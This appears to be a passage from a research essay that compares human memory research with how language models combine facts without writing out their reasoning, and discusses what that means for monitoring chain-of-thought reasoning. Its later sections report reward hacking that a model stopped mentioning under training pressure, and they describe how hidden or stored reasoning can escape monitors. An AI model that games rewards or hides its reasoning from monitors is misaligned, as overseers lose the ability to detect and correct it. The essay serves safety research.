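A language model first extracts the facts and names from each document. The system then finds names that appear in two to ten documents. For each name, the language model reads the facts about it and writes "bridging facts" that connect the documents. If one document said that Russ married Hay and another said that Hay was born in Showing, the index could contain "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" before anyone asked where Russ's spouse was born. This resembles integrative encoding, since a shared item leads the system to store a combined record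 alongside the originals.

Bao and Shi illustrate the method with a question about where the director of the silent film *Aylwin* was born. An ordinary search found that Henry Edwards directed the film but missed the passage about his birthplace, so the model answered "Henry Edwards". IndexRAG found the birthplace, Weston-super-Mare, in a bridging fact. That text apparently didn't mention the film, so the model still had to connect the two when it answered. Preparing the index seems to have helped here mainly by making the missing fact easier to find.

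Other systems do more of their processing after the question arrives. IRCoT alternates between searching and writing a reasoning step, so what it finds can guide the next search. HippoRAG2, whose design draws on theories of the hippocampus, searches a network of linked facts. Both resemble chaining. The table compares methods on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, each of which needs two to four facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for every method.

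| Method | Exactly correct | Search time per question | Language-model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 19.0% | 0.29 seconds | 1 |
| IndexRAG | 22.4% | 0.30 seconds | 1 |
| HippoRAG2 | 23.8% | 3.13 seconds | 2 |
| IRCoT with IndexRAG | 24.6% | 1.08 seconds | 3.2 |

IRCoT without the bridging facts scored 11.1 per cent, lower than a single ordinary search. The test used a small model and allowed IRCoT three reasoning steps, so it may understate what repeated search can do. All the scores are low, which suggests that finding and using the right evidence was difficult for every method.

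### The price of joining early

Preparing connections in advance costs money even if nobody asks about them, while repeated searching raises the cost of answering each question. Building the MuSiQue index cost $3.67 for IndexRAG and $6.56 for HippoRAG2. Writing the bridging facts accounted for only 14 per cent of IndexRAG's cost. Training connections into a model's weights is much more expensive. In the WRAP++ experiments, training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens took 1,024 graphics processors almost two days.

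Early joining also limits which questions benefit. Bridging facts raised MuSiQue scores by 6.2 percentage points on questions that needed two facts, 3.1 points on those that needed three and 1.4 points on those that needed four. The gain shrinks because most bridging facts connect only two documents. They barely helped with questions that require comparing the results of two separate chains, such as which of two films had the younger director. IndexRAG also ignores names that appear in more than ten documents, to avoid trivial connections. This would probably exclude many countries, which were the kind of bridge item that models in the SOCRATES tests handled best from memory.

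Retrieving and reasoning when the question arrives avoids having to predict which connections will be needed, but a bad search can miss a premise. Bridging facts can also push premises out of the search results. On MuSiQue, they reduced the share of relevant original passages among the top ten results from 62 to 53 per cent. The answers still improved, because the model could use the bridging facts. When Bao and Shi left these facts in the index but removed them from the prompt, the score fell to 17.7 per cent.

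Training on rewritten text can be combined with search. When both models used a search system, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 60.4 per cent of the questions about Yang and colleagues' documents, and the version trained on EntiGraph text answered 62.6 per cent. The small gain suggests that search already provided most of the benefit of the extra training.

Mistakes last longer when a system has joined the facts in advance. If the language model invents a connection while building an index, that false statement can turn up whenever someone asks a related question. If Hay turns out to have been born somewhere else, a system that chains the original facts needs only the corrected birthplace, but an index also needs a new version of every bridging fact that relied on the old one. If the conclusion is in the model's weights, someone has to retrain the model or put the correction in its context.

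## What does the comparison predict about reasoning that is not written out?

Suppose a model has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. It can name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing "Hay" in two ways. Training may already have linked Russ with Showing, so the model only has to recall the city. Or the weights may store the two facts separately, and the forward pass connects them when the question arrives. Both are opaque reasoning, because the text contains the city but not how the model reached it. They match the two sides of a dispute in memory research over whether people join premises before a question or in response to it.

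### Why reading the text can miss both

Someone who reads only the model's text sees "Showing" in either case. If the forward pass connected the facts, the steps took place inside the model, and Hay should become active in the earlier layers. Researchers can look for it there, as Biran and colleagues did for John Lennon.

If training stored the conclusion, there are no reasoning steps to find when the model answers, even inside the network. The inference happened earlier, through many small changes to the weights. Once GPT-3.5 had learned from scattered distances that City 50337 was Paris, it could start from that conclusion. A monitor reading the model's text might mistake "City 50337 is Paris" for an ordinary fact that somebody had told the model.

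Researchers with access to a model's internals could distinguish the two cases as follows.

| Test | If training stored the conclusion | If the forward pass connects the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Look for Hay in the internal activity | Hay need not appear | Hay should appear before the city |
| Replace the internal pattern for Hay with another person's | The answer should stay the same | The answer should become the other person's birthplace |
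| Retrain the model to place Hay's birth elsewhere | The old city should persist | The new city should replace it |

The first test is the weakest because a model can activate Hay without using it. The last test resembles one that Kumaran and McClelland suggested, in which people learn a ranking and then learn a premise that contradicts it.

Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found circuits for real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts to the answer. If a model uses both, replacing Hay might change the answer only some of the time.

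### Why hard problems usually leave a written trace

The case for reading a model's reasoning rests on a limit of the architecture. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the more severe harms would require sophisticated planning. A transformer can do only a limited amount of work in one forward pass, so it has to write out a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

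Korbak and colleagues call this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and warn that it may be fragile. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Their argument is about long chains of reasoning. It allows for short chains inside a forward pass, and it doesn't cover conclusions that training has already stored, which need no chain. It is also unclear how long a chain must be for the argument to apply. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that written steps let transformers solve problems they can't solve in a single pass, but add that nobody knows how much these limits matter for models with more than a hundred layers.

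Memory research can't supply that number, but it does suggest which facts a model is likely to combine without writing out its reasoning, and what would make this easier.

### 1. Facts learned recently and apart will mostly need written steps

People can recall an earlier fact while learning a later one, but an ordinary training step doesn't reliably do this. People can also use a recalled item as a new cue, but a standard forward pass has no loop that would let a model do this without writing the item down. The prediction is based on these two limitations.

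The evidence so far fits this prediction. Balesni and colleagues trained four models on pairs of invented facts, and all four did no better than chance at combining them without written steps. The researchers suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question about Russ, but needs it in another form to look up a birthplace. Later work on small transformers supports a version of this explanation.

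However, the difficulty may not depend on how recently a fact was learned, because Karmim and colleagues' models had the same trouble with facts from pretraining. If it depends on how often a model has used the bridge item to get from one fact to another, an obscure fact from pretraining should be as hard to use without writing out the reasoning as one learned recently.

Researchers could test the prediction by teaching a current model with a standard architecture several hundred pairs of invented facts. The two facts in each pair would appear in separate documents, and no text would combine facts through any of the bridge items. After checking that the model recalled each fact, the researchers would ask it questions that require combining the two facts in a pair, to be answered immediately without written reasoning. Accuracy well above chance would count against the prediction. Subramani's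 tests of GPT-6 Astra can't settle the matter because they used well-known facts.

### 2. Facts repeated, mixed or learned together will be combined silently more often

In Zhou's study, volunteers who saw a stream of objects learned the links between them only when the two kinds of pair were interleaved. In Zeithamova and Preston's study, people made slightly more inferences from pairs they had learned on the same day. Both results suggest that a model should combine facts more easily if they repeatedly appear close together in training.

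The evidence is clearest for learning facts together. Llama beat chance when each document contained both facts, but it may just have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing. The answer would then be a stored conclusion, which is harder to detect than steps in a forward pass.

Training on facts mixed with questions that combine them also helps. Wang and colleagues' small transformer learned to chain facts sooner when its training data had more two-hop questions per fact. In Balesni and colleagues' data, each bridge item appeared in only two single facts and one two-hop fact. They acknowledge that training on this data may have done too little to favour chaining.

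Repetition alone has done little. Thirty phrasings of each question did not help models connect Russ with Showing. The rats that heard the sound before the light 32 times seemed to join their memories later than those that heard it 8 times, perhaps because they had learned the order too well. The comparison therefore predicts that repetition will help more when the order and setting vary than when the same sentence is repeated.

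The same may be true of skills. Balesni and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained models on arithmetic with written steps, then gradually removed the steps until the models needed only a small fraction of them. Russin's volunteers changed in a similar way when they went from working through clues to answering from memory. But a model can do some parts of a sum at the same time, so the arithmetic result doesn't show that practice would help as much with a chain of facts.

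A fair test would train copies of one model on the same sentences, the same number of times, and vary only whether related facts appeared in separate blocks, mixed together, or in the same training sequence. The prediction would be wrong if the copies recalled single facts equally well and combined them equally often without writing out the reasoning.

### 3. Accuracy that rises with distance marks a read-off answer, and accuracy that falls marks stepwise work

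Russin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with distance when people answered from a learned order and fell when they stepped through new premises. They found the same contrast in 15 of 18 language models that answered directly. Outsiders can test for this contrast without access to a model's weights.

Two-hop questions have no scale on which to measure distance, but the number of hops can be used instead. A model that recalls a stored conclusion needs only one lookup, however many facts led to it. If it instead connects the facts in a forward pass, it needs one lookup per fact, so its accuracy should fall as the chain gets longer. Astra's accuracy on the airport questions fell from 100 to 20 per cent as the description of the city got longer, which suggests that it was connecting facts one at a time.

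With filler text after the question, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions correctly. If every lookup were equally likely to succeed, each would have a success rate of 77 per cent, and accuracy on three-hop questions would be 46 per cent, but it was 34 per cent. Later lookups may be harder because fewer of the model's layers remain, though the three-hop questions also used different facts.

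Accuracy might fall for other reasons. For example, a document is less likely to contain the conclusion of a long chain than of a short one, so a model that relied entirely on stored conclusions could also do worse as chains got longer. Researchers could avoid this problem by using invented facts, because they would then know exactly which conclusions the training text contained.

Accuracy that rises with distance can also mislead. Russin and colleagues point out that a model could arrange new premises on a scale while reading them, though they expect this to be less common because it takes more work than stepping through them. A model that did this would do better at longer distances even though it had never seen the items before.

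Whether the model reasons before it answers also matters. Russin and colleagues gave small transformers premises that reversed a familiar order. When the networks answered immediately, their answers matched the premises less often than chance on every pair except neighbours. Reasoning in steps gradually corrected this. An answer given without written reasoning may therefore come from the weights even when the relevant premises are in the model's context.

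The prediction would fail if interventions contradicted the accuracy pattern. For example, if researchers erased the internal direction along which a model arranges a familiar ranking and accuracy still rose with the distance between items, the rise would not show that the model read its answers from that ranking. Likewise, if changing the bridge items inside a model did not affect its answers, a fall in accuracy with each extra hop would not show that the model was chaining facts.

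### 4. Loops and extra silent computation will widen what a model can do unseen

In REMERGE, each further pass can extend the chain, so a transformer that runs the same layers more than once should gain a similar ability. The results with small looped transformers and with filler text are consistent with this prediction.

GPT-6 Astra is a much larger test, but not a clean one. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI used looping in part of the model. OpenAI's researchers responded that they had limited its use so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Several of the safety experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored the 2025 monitoring paper.

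Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it wrote no working and solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Much of Astra's improvement may come from better training rather than from looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some changes of architecture improved reasoning without written steps, but so did lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next token in a text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without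 written steps.

Pachocki says that current frontier models, including Astra, have less than twice the computational depth of GPT-4, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an introduction to a Chinese translation of Raschka's essay on the model. That seems a small increase, given how few two-hop questions GPT-4 could answer. Looping could still have a large effect, because reusing layers also lets a model reuse the facts stored in them. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, four layers run twice succeeded where eight separate layers failed.

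Astra's shorter reasoning text is weak evidence for or against hidden reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, attributes it to a stronger model making fewer mistakes and needing fewer written steps. Raschka notes that one model in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna, needs 80 per cent more tokens than its sibling Sol to perform about as well, and nobody concludes from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden. But Astra's written reasoning also contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI's safety report, which is quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

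Researchers could isolate the effect of looping by training two models, one looped and one not, on the same data until they had the same perplexity, with equal computation per token. If the looped model were no better at tasks that take several dependent steps when neither model writes out its reasoning, this prediction would be wrong, at least for loops.

### Where the analogy is weak

A person can remember a conversation after hearing it once, but a language model has no separate episodic store that records each training document this way. Its context is the closest equivalent, but Russin and colleagues compare learning in context to working memory rather than to memory for past events. This objection weakens the second prediction most. People's small advantage for facts learned on the same day may depend on one memory reactivating another, and the models in Prato and colleagues' study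 showed a comparable benefit mainly when two articles shared a training sequence. The objection weakens the first prediction less, because that prediction relies on models lacking what people have.

Models also train on far more data than the volunteers in these experiments, who typically study a pair a few times. The two-layer transformer that learned a ranking of seven images answered about 1.8 million training questions. Human experiments can suggest that mixing facts will help, but we can't use them to estimate how many mixed examples a model needs.

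A transformer can also succeed in ways that have no known equivalent in the brain. It can store a second copy of a fact in its upper layers and use it for the second step of a chain. A large enough model, trained on enough text, might store copies of even obscure facts in whichever layers reasoning requires them. The first prediction would then fail for reasons unrelated to the hippocampus.

A similar pattern of behaviour in people and transformers can't show that both work the same way, because two different mechanisms can produce nearly the same scores even within one species. For example, REMERGE and a model with joined memories fitted Banino and colleagues' human data almost equally well. Much of the evidence from language models also came before these predictions and helped to shape them, so new experiments would be stronger evidence than the existing fit.

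### Reasoning that a model leaves unsaid

All four predictions are about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A model may also leave out reasoning it could have written down, and training can encourage this.

In October 2026, Google published an estimate of how reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, are affected when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google based it on an analysis of an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures are from Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon*, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

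| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of reward hacks, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the rise was measured from features of the solutions, not by counting hacks.

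In a similar run where the training signal was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often. But this was a single small run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The experiment doesn't show that the model learned to do more reasoning in its forward pass. Taking a shortcut may need so little reasoning that the model could do it just as well without writing about it. Pressure on the written reasoning can't easily remove steps that the model has to write down to succeed, unless the model finds another way to word them. The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing therefore limits how much it can leave out, and the four predictions are partly about how that limit might change.

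People can also know more than they report. In Kumaran and Ludwig's galaxy experiment, people arranging the pictures showed knowledge of the order that a questionnaire missed. But nobody had rewarded them for keeping quiet, whereas training apparently gave Google's model an incentive to do so.

OpenAI separately measured what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improved performance without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, could increase control over the chain of thought, as could training on text written by models. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

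### From trivia to monitoring

Balesni and colleagues warn researchers not to use two-hop questions as a proxy for how well monitoring works. The models' failure to combine two invented facts could make monitoring look safer than it is, since the same models succeeded under other conditions. High scores on real facts could make it look less safe than it is, if the models had only memorised the answers.

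They recommend testing the whole system instead. A model would attempt realistic tasks while a second model, the monitor, read its chain of thought, and the researchers would count how often the monitor caught bad behaviour. The test would cover reasoning about information in the context, where Llama could connect two invented facts that it could not connect from its weights.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports tests closer to this. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor. Most frontier models were monitorable, though not perfectly. In more recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute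 had expected.

Two-hop questions can still help explain such a decline. A monitor might start to miss more because the model has stored more conclusions, become better at connecting facts in its forward pass, or stopped including reasoning it could write out. Researchers need to know which, because more written reasoning might help in the last case but would not recover the derivation of a conclusion the model learned months earlier.
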